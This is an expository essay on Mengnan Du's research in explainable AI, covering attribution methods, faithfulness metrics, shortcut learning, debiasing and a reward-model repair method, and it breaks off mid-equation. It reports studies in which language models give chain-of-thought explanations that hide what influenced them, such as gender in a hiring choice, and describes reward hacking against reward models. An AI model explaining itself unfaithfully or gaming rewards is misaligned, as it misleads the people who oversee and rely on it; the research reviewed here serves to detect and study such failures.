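# Mengnan Du on what explanation methods can and cannot deliver

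## How did Mengnan Du's account of explanation move from single predictions to model internals?

Interpretable machine learning, or explainable AI, is the part of computer science that tries to explain the behaviour of machine-learning models in terms people can understand. Nobody writes a modern model's decision rules by hand. Instead, training sets millions or billions of numbers inside the model, without giving reasons for their values. Some explanation methods score the parts of an input, such as the words of a sentence, by how much each contributed to the output. Others try to work out what the components inside the model compute.

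Mengnan Du has studied both explanations of single predictions and the internals of models. He earned his doctorate in computer science at Texas A&M University under Xia Hu, then taught at the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), and is now an assistant professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, according to his homepage, *Mengnan Du*. NJIT lists him as principal investigator of a project on shortcuts, begun in October 2023. Shortcuts are cues that predict the answer in the training data but not in general. Three overview papers, from 2020, 2023 and 2024, show how his account of explanation changed. Du is first author of the 2020 paper and last author of the other two, which Haiyan Zhao led, so the views in those two are shared with his coauthors.

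### One film review, several kinds of explanation

Suppose a sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews positive or negative, assigns a probability of 0.80 to "positive" for the sentence "The plot drags, but the acting is superb." A local explanation accounts for that one output, while a global explanation accounts for how the classifier works in general, for instance which of its components respond to praise. Du, Liu and Hu (2020) say in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* that global explanations help people trust a model and local ones help them trust a prediction.

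If the classifier is a linear model, which adds up one weight per word, anyone can read the explanation from the weights. Du and his co-authors call this intrinsic interpretability, and they put decision trees and rule-based models in the same group. A deep network cannot be read this way, so a researcher has to apply a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. The simple model may predict less accurately, while the post-hoc method leaves the network's accuracy unchanged but only approximates what the network does.

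The most common local explanation is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input. The simplest method is leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and measures how much the classifier's probability drops. If deleting "superb" lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.35, the word scores 0.45. If deleting "drags" instead raises it to 0.90, that word scores −0.10. The method treats words as independent, but they often aren't. In "not bad", for example, each word's effect depends on the other. The shortened sentences may also look unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier can respond to them erratically.

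Gradient methods leave the sentence whole. The classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers, and calculus gives the rate at which the output would change if one of those numbers moved slightly:

sⱼ = ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ

Here f is the classifier and xⱼ is the jth component of its input. A large derivative marks a place where the output is sensitive. Trouble comes when the classifier is already close to certain, because the output curve is then nearly flat and even the decisive word can get a derivative near zero. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this by starting from a neutral baseline x′, such as an input of all zeros, and moving in a straight line to the real review, adding up gradients on the way:

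IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

The scores then sum to the difference between the outputs for the review and the baseline. But Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that nobody has settled how to choose the baseline. The straight line from the baseline to the review also passes mostly through points that don't correspond to words.

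All these scores apply to the words. To get from the words to the 0.80, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. A researcher might find a neuron whose activation rises whenever a text contains praise. This finding would describe the model's internals, and it would hold for many reviews, including ones the classifier gets wrong.

### The 2020 review already looked inside

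Du, Liu and Hu (2018) circulated their review as a preprint before publishing it in *Communications of the ACM* in January 2020. They sort explanation methods first into intrinsic and post-hoc, then into global and local. The review goes beyond attribution. For deep networks, they identify global explanation with understanding what the neurons at intermediate layers represent.

Their main example is activation maximisation, a search for the input that most activates a chosen neuron: x* = argmax f_l(x) − R(x). The first term is the activation of a neuron in layer l, and the second is a penalty on unnatural inputs. Without a good penalty, the search tends to return unrecognisable noise that still activates the neuron. With a good penalty, researchers found vision neurons that respond to both human and animal faces. In text networks, others found that most units had no evident meaning, but a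 few tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

Du and colleagues also criticize perturbation and gradient attribution methods for ignoring internal representations that "might contain rich information for interpretation". Two of the remedies they describe come from Du's earlier work. One turns a vision network's internal representation back into an image, together with a mask that locates the object. The other follows a text network's hidden states and splits its prediction into a contribution from each word. Both methods still explain single predictions, but they use the network's internals to do so.

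The three authors next wanted explanations for ordinary people. They complain that researchers had designed explanations around their own intuitions. A long vector of importance scores suits a developer looking for a bug far better than someone whose bank has just refused them a mortgage. That person wants to know why the neighbour got one, or what income would have changed the answer, and would be content with the top two reasons. In the review's outline of the field's future, explanations first become more faithful, then help improve the models, and finally become user-friendly. Faithfulness means how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and the three authors regard measuring it as an open problem.

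### The 2023 survey's case for new methods

Zhao and colleagues organize their 2023 survey around two approaches to using language models. In the fine-tuning approach, developers train a network such as BERT on general text and then train it further on labelled examples of one task. These models typically have up to a billion parameters. In the prompting approach, a much larger model receives a film review, for example, along with an instruction, and writes an answer without extra training on film reviews. They divide prompted models into base models and assistants, such as GPT-4 and Claude, which developers make by training base models further on instructions and human feedback.

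For fine-tuned models, the questions stay close to those of 2020, such as which words mattered and what the neurons encode. Prompted models raise new questions, including how a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt and why it does better when it writes out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought prompting). Zhao and colleagues introduce the half of the survey on prompted models by stating that traditional explanation methods are unsuitable at the new scale. They give three reasons in three sentences, with one citation and no measurements, so each reason needs checking against the evidence elsewhere in the survey.

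The survey's introduction first discusses computation, which is a real obstacle for some methods and a slight one for others. A plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however long the text is. The 2020 review had already listed needing so few passes as an advantage of back-propagation methods. Integrated gradients repeats both passes at every step along its path. SHAP, which uses a rule from cooperative game theory to divide credit among the words, considers every subset of them. An exact calculation covers 256 subsets for the eight-word review above and more than a billion for a thirty-word review, so practitioners estimate the values instead. The number of subsets grows with the length of the input, and a larger model needs more computation for each run.

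What counted as "infeasible" also changed. The survey itself covers influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a given output and require a lot of computation even on medium-sized models. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic found an approximation that needs less computation and ran it on a model of 52 billion parameters. The evidence supports only the milder objection in Zhao and colleagues' introduction, that attribution "could demand substantial computational power" and becomes less practical in products for end users.

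The next reason, the most interesting and least developed, is that prompted models rely on reasoning, which Du and colleagues say makes explanations of individual examples "much less meaningful". The claim has some merit. When the output is a chain of inferences rather than a label, a score for the word "superb" reveals little about the steps in between. Some of what researchers most want to know also concerns behaviour across many prompts. Wei and colleagues, for example, gave models examples with the labels flipped, so that praise counted as negative. Large models learned to follow the flipped labels and small ones could not, which a heat map over a single review would not show.

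Yet local methods keep producing results in the chapters that follow. Wu and colleagues computed gradient scores for chain-of-thought prompts and found that such prompts make the influence of the question's words more stable, which may be why the answers are correct more consistently. This use of an old attribution method tells us something modest about reasoning prompts, since it compares prompts and does not reconstruct the reasoning. The alternatives that Zhao and colleagues recommend also explain individual examples. A written chain of thought accounts for one answer, and an influence function traces one output to training data. The survey also reports at some length that a chain of thought can leave out what influenced the answer. When Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always "(A)", the models' written reasoning failed to acknowledge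 the influence of that pattern. So the argument counts against word scores as a full account of a reasoning model, but not against explaining single outputs.

The objection to surrogate models is that a simple stand-in cannot capture the workings of a very large network. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, makes many small variations on the film review, records the classifier's outputs and fits a linear model to them. But as the 2020 review explains, this stand-in is meant to match the original only in a small neighbourhood around one input. Where even that neighbourhood is too irregular for a linear model, if-then rules can do better. The same review warned that the approximation may be too loose to trust, a weakness that predates large language models. Size plausibly makes it worse, but Zhao and colleagues do not test this by comparing surrogates on small and large networks.

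They also report an experiment that reverses the idea by using a more capable model to simulate part of a weaker one. OpenAI had GPT-4 describe what activates individual neurons in the older GPT-2 XL, then predict each neuron's activations on new text from the description alone. OpenAI scored each description by how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. More than 1,000 neurons got high-scoring descriptions.

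The three reasons justify new methods without ruling out the old ones, and the survey's contents fit that reading. It covers perturbation, gradients, surrogates and decomposition at length. Its section on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's internal computations from its parts and their connections, is shorter and warier. Researchers in that field look for circuits, small groups of connected components that carry out a recognisable function. Zhao and colleagues object that large networks, unlike electronic circuits, can keep working after entire layers are removed, and that most hypotheses about circuits had never been tested on a large model. They cite one attempt, by Lieberum and colleagues on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Several tools still worked at that scale, but the results were mixed enough that Zhao and colleagues called for further investigation.

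### From methods to findings

A few months later the group turned to what explanation techniques have revealed about the models themselves. In *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) say that earlier surveys, including their own, either summarise techniques or discuss their uses. The paper reviews other people's experiments under three headings: how components make up a model's knowledge, what its internal representations encode, and how its abilities develop during training.

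The clearest example under the first heading is the induction head, an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If "Greta Gerwig" occurs early on and "Greta" appears again, the head raises the score of "Gerwig" as the next word. It relies on another head in an earlier layer for information about which word followed which. When researchers disabled or altered induction heads, the model's ability to learn from its prompt also changed, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the full theory covers two-layer networks made only of attention, and real language models have many layers and other components.

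Researchers usually study representations with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a network only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and could then recover the state of the board from its activations. Gurnee and Tegmark found that several language models represent places and dates along simple directions in activation space, and that these representations reach their best quality by about the middle layers, though nobody had explained why.

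The paper departs furthest from a post-hoc view when it discusses training, because explaining a finished model doesn't show how it developed. Its central case is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, and abruptly, starts to do well on new ones. Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. They found that it used Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities, and that the circuit for doing so had grown steadily before the sudden improvement. The network then shed what it had memorised. Zhao and colleagues write that research had uncovered only a small fraction of what large models encode, and that the practical gains in editing, pruning and aligning models were "relatively modest".

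Du's account added methods for studying model internals to those for explaining single predictions. The 2024 paper cites lack of space for leaving out concept-based, example-based and counterfactual explanations, and says these might complement the methods it covers. Interest in internals goes back to the 2018 preprint, but the main question changed from why a model gave a particular output to how the model works at all.

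The later papers dropped or questioned some of the earlier ideas. Inherently interpretable models were one of the three lines of research in 2020, but the 2023 survey gives them no section. Attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each part of its input, appeared in 2020 as a way for a model to explain itself. By 2023, Zhao and colleagues were describing an unresolved dispute over whether they explain anything. The mortgage applicant is also missing from the 2024 paper, which considers only uses for people who build models, whereas Du, Liu and Hu had made user-friendly explanations the eventual goal.

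Attribution returned as part of the newer tools. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Du co-authored, uses gradients to identify the influential entries in a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary.

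## How can we tell whether an explanation reflects what the model did?

Methods that score words and methods that pick out sparse autoencoder features can both be wrong, and their errors are hard to catch because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare against. A developer can measure a sentiment classifier's accuracy by comparing its labels with the ones people gave the same reviews, but has no similar reference for what led the classifier to each label. Zhao and colleagues count this among the main challenges in their 2023 survey, since it makes it hard to measure faithfulness or even to choose between two methods that disagree.

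### Why human judgement is not enough

When people judge an explanation, they measure its plausibility, meaning how sensible it seems to them, rather than its faithfulness to what the model did. In one of the survey's examples, a model has to fill in the name of a country that "was established on July 4, 1776". Annotators mark the date as the evidence for "the United States", and an explanation scores well if it picks the same words. But suppose the model would have written "the United States" in almost any sentence about a country, because the name is so common in its training text. A faithful explanation would then leave out the date and score poorly, while one that highlighted the date would score well despite being unfaithful.

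Four years earlier, in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) had proposed three criteria for evaluating explanations. Generalizability is whether the knowledge in an explanation holds up on new data. Fidelity is their word for faithfulness. Persuasibility is how useful and comprehensible people find the explanation. It is close to plausibility but depends more on the audience. For example, the engineers of a self-driving car may want a detailed explanation, while its driver needs a short one. They also cite an experiment in which people's satisfaction with explanations had no clear relation to how accurate the explanations were.

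Their proposal for combining the criteria is less convincing. They suggest that an overall grade could be a weighted sum, which could let an unfaithful explanation score well by being persuasive. Yet they warn that aiming for user satisfaction could produce explanations that persuade users "instead of actually interpreting systems". They also want fidelity measures to account for the model's performance, because a faithful explanation of a badly trained model may look like a bad explanation. But a developer looking for a bug needs that faithful explanation.

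The 2023 survey isn't quite consistent about human evaluation either. Its chapter on evaluation cites Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that tests of faithfulness shouldn't involve people, but its list of challenges suggests both human evaluation and synthetic datasets as possible ways to address the lack of ground truth. Of the two, only synthetic datasets can help test faithfulness. For example, researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether an attribution method finds it.

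### Removing words and keeping words

Most tests of attribution alter the input and do not involve people. Zhao and colleagues describe two measures from DeYoung and colleagues (2020). Let m(x) be the probability the model assigns to its predicted class for the input x, and let r be the words the explanation picks out.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's probability for its prediction falls when the words in the explanation are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words are kept, so lower is better. In the invented example below, two explanations consist of different words from the same film review.

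| | Full review | Chosen words removed | Only chosen words kept | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Explanation B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

A wins on comprehensiveness and B on sufficiency. Both results can be right, because reviews often contain more evidence than the classifier needs. B's words are almost enough on their own, but the rest of the review also contains some praise, so removing B's words changes the prediction less. A's words cover more of the evidence but support the prediction a little less well out of context. Choosing a single winner requires deciding whether the explanation should list everything that mattered or just enough to justify the answer.

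The same thing happens with real methods. Zhao and colleagues report Chan and colleagues' finding that the explanation that ranks best on a third measure can rank worst on sufficiency. This third measure is the fraction of words that must be removed before the predicted label changes. A paper that reports only one measure can therefore make its method look better than a rival that would score higher on another.

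The altered inputs cause the same problem as in leave-one-out attribution, since a review reduced to three adjectives is unlike the training data. The classifier's probability may drop because the evidence is gone or because the sentence no longer makes sense, and the score does not separate the two. Feng and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which models stayed highly confident when the remaining words were nonsense. So B's 0.88 might reflect overconfidence about a fragment. When the method being tested also deletes words, the test can share its errors. Researchers can keep the altered text closer to natural language, as the survey recommends, but any replacement words add their own evidence.

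Yang and colleagues identified two deeper limits in 2019. Interactions between features can hide one feature's importance, so a change in the output doesn't reliably measure a feature's causal effect. Existing tests also don't show whether another explanation would do equally well, as with A and B.

Another approach is to set rules that a faithful method should obey. For example, attribution scores should not change when a constant shift of the input leaves the prediction unchanged. Such rules can expose a bad method, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that each covers only one aspect of faithfulness. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025) criticise both comparison with ideal explanations and reliance on the model's sensitivity to important inputs. Their measure, AXE, uses neither. They show that it can help detect fairwashing, the use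 of misleading explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

### When the model explains itself

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency only work for explanations that pick words from the input. An explanation written as a sentence, such as "the reviewer admired the cast", may pick none. Atanasova and colleagues (2023) therefore insert words that change a model's prediction and count its new explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention them. They also turn explanations into new inputs to see whether the prediction stays the same. Zhao and colleagues object that both tests introduce new phrasing, which makes it hard to judge faithfulness fairly.

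For prompted models, the survey relies on three studies from 2023, which tested models that are now outdated. Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which did not mention the pattern of "(A)" answers in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that chain-of-thought reasoning could be unfaithful on some tasks, and that smaller models tended to reason more faithfully than larger, more capable ones. If that held generally, improving a model's performance would not make its explanations more faithful.

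Chen and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do on other inputs. Suppose a model rejects a mortgage application and its explanation is that the applicant's income is too low. A reader would expect the model to approve the same application with a much higher income. They measured how often such predictions were right (precision) and how varied the cases were that people could predict from the explanation (generality). Precision was low for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues discuss this experiment under plausibility, but it also bears on faithfulness, because an explanation that leads readers to wrong predictions probably misdescribes the model's criteria.

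These experiments test more than one property. Following Siegel and colleagues, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, where the reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision, from causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the written text. Only text that the model writes before its answer can be causally faithful. Reasoning can also influence the answer and still omit something that shaped the reasoning. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, accordingly require both a coherent stance from the reasoning through to the answer and a causal effect of the reasoning on the answer, which they test by intervening on the model's output.

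Omissions are still easy to find. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, define unfaithfulness as a gap between the concepts an explanation implies were influential and the concepts that were. In one example, GPT-3.5 chooses between two candidates for a nursing job. It was more than twice as likely to choose the woman, even after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, but it explained its choices in terms of skills and age and never mentioned gender. On medical questions, they found explanations that were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

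Researchers disagree about how much it proves when a chain of thought omits a hint that influenced the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that tests based on planted hints count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many components, and any short text has to leave much of it out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint tests counted as faithful under other tests. When Zaman and Srivastava allowed the models more computation for their answers, the models mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90 percent of the time in some settings. The researchers also found that a hint could affect the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned in it.

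This is a good reason not to dismiss a chain of thought just because it doesn't mention a hint. But it would not reassure the rejected nurse. An explanation that leaves out gender is useless for checking bias, whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete.

### FaithLM's contrary hints

*FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Du wrote with ten others, presents a method that aims to both measure and improve the faithfulness of written explanations. It starts from the idea that if an explanation gives the real reason for an answer, contradicting it should change the answer. First, the model under study, the target, answers a question. Another language model, the explainer, receives the question and answer and writes an explanation. A model of the same kind then writes a statement with the opposite meaning. The researchers add this statement to the input and ask the target the question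 again. The score is the rate at which answers change.

An earlier draft, *FaithLM* (2024), illustrates the scoring with a question about apple trees that the target answers with "farmland". The explanation that apple trees are abundant on farmland adds little to the answer and scores 0, while the explanation that they need open spaces and fertile soil scores 1.

The explainer then receives its previous attempts and their scores and tries to write a better explanation. This loop stops when the answer changes or after twenty steps. Another loop improves the instruction that asks for explanations, scoring each version on a small sample of training questions. The improved instructions also outperformed a hand-written one on two related datasets not used for tuning.

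The draft's experiments covered 500 commonsense questions (ECQA), 500 questions about causes and effects (COPA) and 300 reading-comprehension questions (TriviaQA-Long). GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-2 wrote explanations for the answers of Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, two small models from 2023. FaithLM's explanations scored higher than two baselines on all three datasets. On a further set of medical questions, FaithLM scored 0.96, against 0.70 for explanations written in a single pass and 0.47 for chains of thought used as explanations.

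Those are large gains on the contrary-hint score, but a flipped answer shows only that the target responded to the hint, not that it had relied on the explanation beforehand. In another of the draft's examples, the question is where to put coins you want to bring with you, and the target wrongly answers "desk". The explainer suggests that desks often have drawers where coins could be stored. This is a guess, since the explainer has no access to the target's activations or reasoning. The target might have picked "desk" because the word often occurs near "coins" in its training text. It could still change its answer when given a hint that desks have nowhere to keep coins, because that is a reason to reject "desk" whatever led to the choice.

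The test can also fail a true explanation. A target model may keep its answer because it identifies the hint as false, or because the answer had two good reasons behind it and the hint denies only one. Chuang and colleagues state that their theoretical analysis shows the score to be a sound estimator of faithfulness. That result applies to a real model only if the model's response to the hint depends on whether it used the contradicted claim, which is in doubt. The hint must also actually contradict the claim. In a check of 100 sampled explanations, two automatic classifiers judged that at most 86 percent of the hints for ECQA and 82 percent for COPA had the opposite meaning.

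A control could help distinguish answers that flip because the model relied on the stated reason from answers that flip because the model is easily swayed by hints. Researchers could write hints that contradict explanations they know to be wrong and count how often these hints flip the answer. Flips would be evidence that the real explanations are faithful only if hints contradicting those explanations flipped the answer more often.

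Refining explanations against the score makes the score an even weaker test. FaithLM has up to twenty chances to flip an answer, while the single-pass baseline has one. The draft also runs the target models with some randomness in their output, so an answer can change between runs even if the hint has no effect. If, for illustration, each attempt had an independent 15 percent chance of flipping the answer for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, 96 percent of explanations would pass within twenty tries (1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.96). The true rate may be much lower, but a fair comparison would also give the baseline twenty attempts.

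*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives evidence that searching for word-level explanations with high scores can produce wrong ones. The researchers searched for the explanations that did best on a chosen metric, using models whose important words they knew because they had planted them. The search found exactly the right words for some kinds of planted text but missed them for others. Plain gradients recovered several kinds of planted text reasonably well, even though they did poorly on most of the metrics.

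The draft's other check on FaithLM compares its explanations with human-written ones from ECQA, and finds that they resemble the human ones more than the baselines' explanations do. This supports their plausibility but not their faithfulness, because the human writers were justifying the correct answer and knew nothing about how Vicuna or Phi-2 reached its answers. When the target model answers wrongly, a close match could be a bad sign. A better check would be one that wasn't used to refine the explanations, such as whether they help people predict the target model's answers to related questions.

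## Can explanations find and help fix shortcuts, bias and hallucination?

An explanation may help a developer find a fault even when nobody can check the explanation directly. In *Usable XAI*, first posted in 2024, Wu and colleagues, including Du, argue for judging explanations partly by how useful they are. Diagnosis is the use that Du's papers defend most consistently, from a 2021 study of language classifiers to a 2026 method for repairing reward models. But a successful repair is weak evidence that the explanation behind it was faithful, because the model may have improved for some other reason, and a repair that uses no explanation may work just as well.

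### Shortcuts in language classifiers

The best-documented case is natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for MNLI, a standard training set, and often made a contradiction by adding "not" or "never". A classifier can therefore get many answers right by spotting "never", without comparing the sentences.

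Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, looked for such shortcuts in two small language models, BERT-base and DistilBERT. They ranked the words in the training set by local mutual information, which combines how strongly a word w is tied to a label y with how often the two occur together:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y|w) / p(y))

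If "never" and "eclipse" both appear with the contradiction label 80 percent of the time, but "never" is 1,000 times as common, its LMI is 1,000 times as high. LMI values therefore have a long-tailed distribution, in which a few words, mainly function words, negations, numbers and punctuation, have high values and a large number of more informative words have low ones. The researchers called the top 5 percent the head.

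They then used integrated gradients to find the words that contributed most to each prediction. On MNLI, the top word was in the head for 25.3 percent of training examples, and at least one of the top three words was in the head for 66.0 percent. The figures for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, were 10.8 and 31.4 percent. These numbers are hard to interpret because common words make up much of any sentence, so a word picked at random would often be in the head too. Stronger evidence of shortcuts is that the top word was in the hypothesis for 76 to 96 percent of MNLI examples, depending on the label, although the hypothesis is usually the shorter sentence and cannot determine the answer by itself.

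The classifiers also learned shortcuts early. When the researchers trained a model first on the half of the data with the strongest signs of shortcuts, its validation accuracy rose quickly, then fell when they switched to the harder half.

A shortcut score, b, combines both observations into a number from 0 to 1 for each training example. One part records whether either of the two top words is in the head. The other compares the model's explanation after one pass through the data with its explanation at the end of training. A close match suggests that the model began relying on a cue early.

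The repair method, LTGR, trains a new copy of the classifier on softened versions of the original's predictions. If the original gives label j a probability of pⱼ, the softened target is:

sⱼ = pⱼ^(1−b) / Σₖ pₖ^(1−b)

With b = 0.5, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. With b = 0 they stay the same, and with b = 1 all three become equal. The new copy is trained mostly on these targets and partly on the true labels, which encourages lower confidence when an example contains a strong shortcut.

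The table gives BERT-base's accuracy in percent. Product of experts, one of the rival methods, trains the classifier alongside a model that has learned only the bias, and needs no explanations.

| Test set | Original | LTGR | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | 84.20 | 84.39 | 82.19 |
| MNLI, hard | 75.38 | 77.12 | 77.08 |
| HANS | 52.17 | 58.03 | 58.57 |
| FEVER, ordinary | 85.10 | 85.46 | 82.35 |
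| FEVER, Symmetric 1 | 54.01 | 57.88 | 58.09 |
| FEVER, Symmetric 2 | 62.40 | 65.03 | 64.27 |

The sets not marked "ordinary" contain out-of-distribution data. HANS, for example, includes pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning, such as "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". In the symmetric sets, each telltale word appears in both supported and refuted claims.

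For a third benchmark, the researchers planted a shortcut. They put a double quotation mark before the hypothesis in 10 percent of the entailment training examples and before every hypothesis in the hard test set. DistilBERT labelled every test example as entailment. After LTGR, it got 30 percent of the contradictions and 18 percent of the neutral examples right, so the mark still caused it to get most of them wrong. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI data barely changed, from 81.96 percent to 82.10 percent.

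### Did the explanations produce the improvement?

LTGR's gains are modest. The repaired BERT-base scored 58 percent on HANS, where guessing scores 50. Its accuracy before the repair was also unusually low, because the researchers had added a more complex classification head to make the explanations easier to compute. They acknowledge that this head may have worsened the shortcut problem. Product of experts did about as well on the out-of-distribution sets without using any explanations. LTGR's advantage was on ordinary data, where it kept its accuracy while product of experts lost two to three points.

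As a control, Du and colleagues shuffled the shortcut scores among the training examples. Accuracy on HANS still rose from 52.17 to 55.28 percent, more than half of the full method's gain, so softer targets seem to help on HANS even when they are assigned to the wrong examples. On the hard MNLI set, though, the shuffled scores lowered accuracy to 73.66 percent, while the real ones raised it to 77.12. This suggests that the real scores contain some information about which examples should get softer targets, but it doesn't prove that the classifier used the highlighted words. An example whose explanation settles early may just be easy, and softening the targets for easy examples could help even if the explanations were wrong about individual words.

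In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested attribution more directly. They planted artificial words in some training examples, made those words determine the label, and checked that the trained model had learned the rule. Its accuracy was nearly 100 percent on new examples with the planted words, while a model trained on the original data did no better than chance. They then counted how often each attribution method ranked the planted words at the top.

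When a single shortcut word was planted in short film reviews, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline found it in BERT only 29 percent of the time. The size of the plain gradient (its L2 norm) found it 99 percent of the time. On an LSTM, an older kind of network, the same version of integrated gradients found single words almost perfectly. Methods that found single words often did worse when the shortcut depended on two words or on their order.

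These results don't carry over directly to the 2021 shortcut study. Du and colleagues also used an all-zero baseline, but they combined the gradients differently and explained only the classification head, which contained an LSTM. Explaining only the head also makes the scores harder to interpret, because BERT has already mixed each word's representation with those of its neighbours. A high score at "never" may therefore partly reflect the rest of the sentence.

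Bastings and colleagues also point out that highlighting words suits shortcuts that consist of words. A developer would struggle to spot a grammatical rule from a dozen highlights. Attribution can also raise false alarms by pointing to a cue the model doesn't use. A developer who suspects a particular word can test it by adding or removing it, but one with no initial suspicion gets much less help.

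### How much of this applies to newer models?

In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, a review later accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) list explanations among several ways to detect shortcuts. Developers can also test models on out-of-distribution data, deliberately misleading inputs or sentences with scrambled word order. Models trained on scrambled sentences still did well on many tasks, which suggests that the tasks required little grammar. Explanations can suggest why a model failed. One study traced predictions back to training examples and found that the most influential examples shared the same flaw, such as heavy overlap between premise and hypothesis.

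Du and colleagues report that the repairs had achieved little. Repaired versions of BERT-base stayed below 70 percent on HANS, and RoBERTa-base, a similar model with better pre-training, could beat them without any repair. Another study examined the internals of supposedly debiased models and found that they encoded more bias than before. Du and colleagues suggest that the improvement may have come from the classification head, with the shortcut still present in the layers below. If so, a repaired model can do well on the test data and still return to the shortcut after further training.

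Most of this evidence concerns models with fewer than a billion parameters. The review also covers early tests of GPT-3, which did better than BERT and RoBERTa in most out-of-distribution settings. But GPT-3 still did much worse on HANS examples that contradicted the shortcut than on those that fitted it. Later, *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reported that large language models still used shortcuts and that a few worked examples in the prompt did not solve the problem. Its models are now dated too, so this evidence doesn't show how often today's models rely on the word cues that misled BERT.

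Du's group used softened targets again in Soft Label Encoding, which He, Du and three colleagues published in 2024. The method estimates how much each training example relies on shortcuts and moves some of the label's weight to a dummy class. It improved out-of-distribution accuracy on two tasks.

### Words that carry bias indirectly

Social bias can work like a shortcut. A classifier may learn that a surname or a postcode predicts a rejected mortgage. Developers often try to prevent this by balancing the training data, swapping words that name a group, such as "he" and "she". But other words may carry the same information. If most texts about softball in a dataset concern women, "softball" can still indicate gender after the pronouns are balanced.

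Data-Debias, by Li, Du and three colleagues (2024), uses integrated gradients to search for these implicit bias words. A high score shows that a word influences the prediction, but not that the word is biased. In a review, "superb" may score high because it is good evidence. The researchers therefore train a deliberately biased model and strengthen its bias over several rounds, so that the most influential words are more likely to be the ones that carry the bias. They use the words from the last round to help debias the original model. On three classification tasks, they report better debiasing results than the other methods they compared, with predictive performance preserved.

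Amplifying the bias helps the search, but the explanation then describes the biased model, which may rely on words that the original hardly used. Better fairness after the repair would show that the list of words was useful, but to learn whether the original model had used those words, a researcher would have to change them in its inputs and see whether its decisions changed.

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a study by other researchers, examined attribution to input words in hate-speech detection. It found that these explanations could identify biased predictions and help reduce bias during training, but were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. A developer could therefore use them to investigate a suspicious decision, but should compare models by measuring how each model's decisions differ across groups.

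More recent methods also look for bias inside the model. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* identifies adjectives and nouns that trigger stereotypes in large language models, uses integrated gradients to trace the bias to particular neurons, and edits those neurons' activations. This avoids retraining the model or changing the user's prompt.

### Repairing reward models from the inside

Developers often train language models using a reward model, which scores the quality of each answer. In reward hacking, an answer gets a high score through features that often accompany good answers, such as length or polish, without being any better. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), with Du as last author, presents a test for this weakness and a method for reducing it.

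The test, RewardHackBench, contains 1,203 pairs of answers and covers 13 patterns of reward hacking, including fake authority, missing steps in the reasoning, missing caveats and answers to a slightly different question. Most pairs (784) concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York lawyers drafted or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, and three law students checked the results. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

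Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, chose the good answer in 68 to 84 percent of the test pairs. Some did far worse on particular patterns. GRM-Llama-3.2, with 3 billion parameters, chose the good answer only 21 percent of the time when the bad one left out necessary caveats.

HARVE repairs the last step of the calculation. These reward models turn an answer into a list of final activations, h, and multiply it by a list of weights, w, called the reward head, to get a score. For each of the three or four legal and policy patterns on which a model did worst, the researchers collected the training pairs that had fooled it. They subtracted the good answer's activations from the bad one's and averaged the differences, which gave one direction per pattern. If P is the projection onto all of these directions together, the edited head is:

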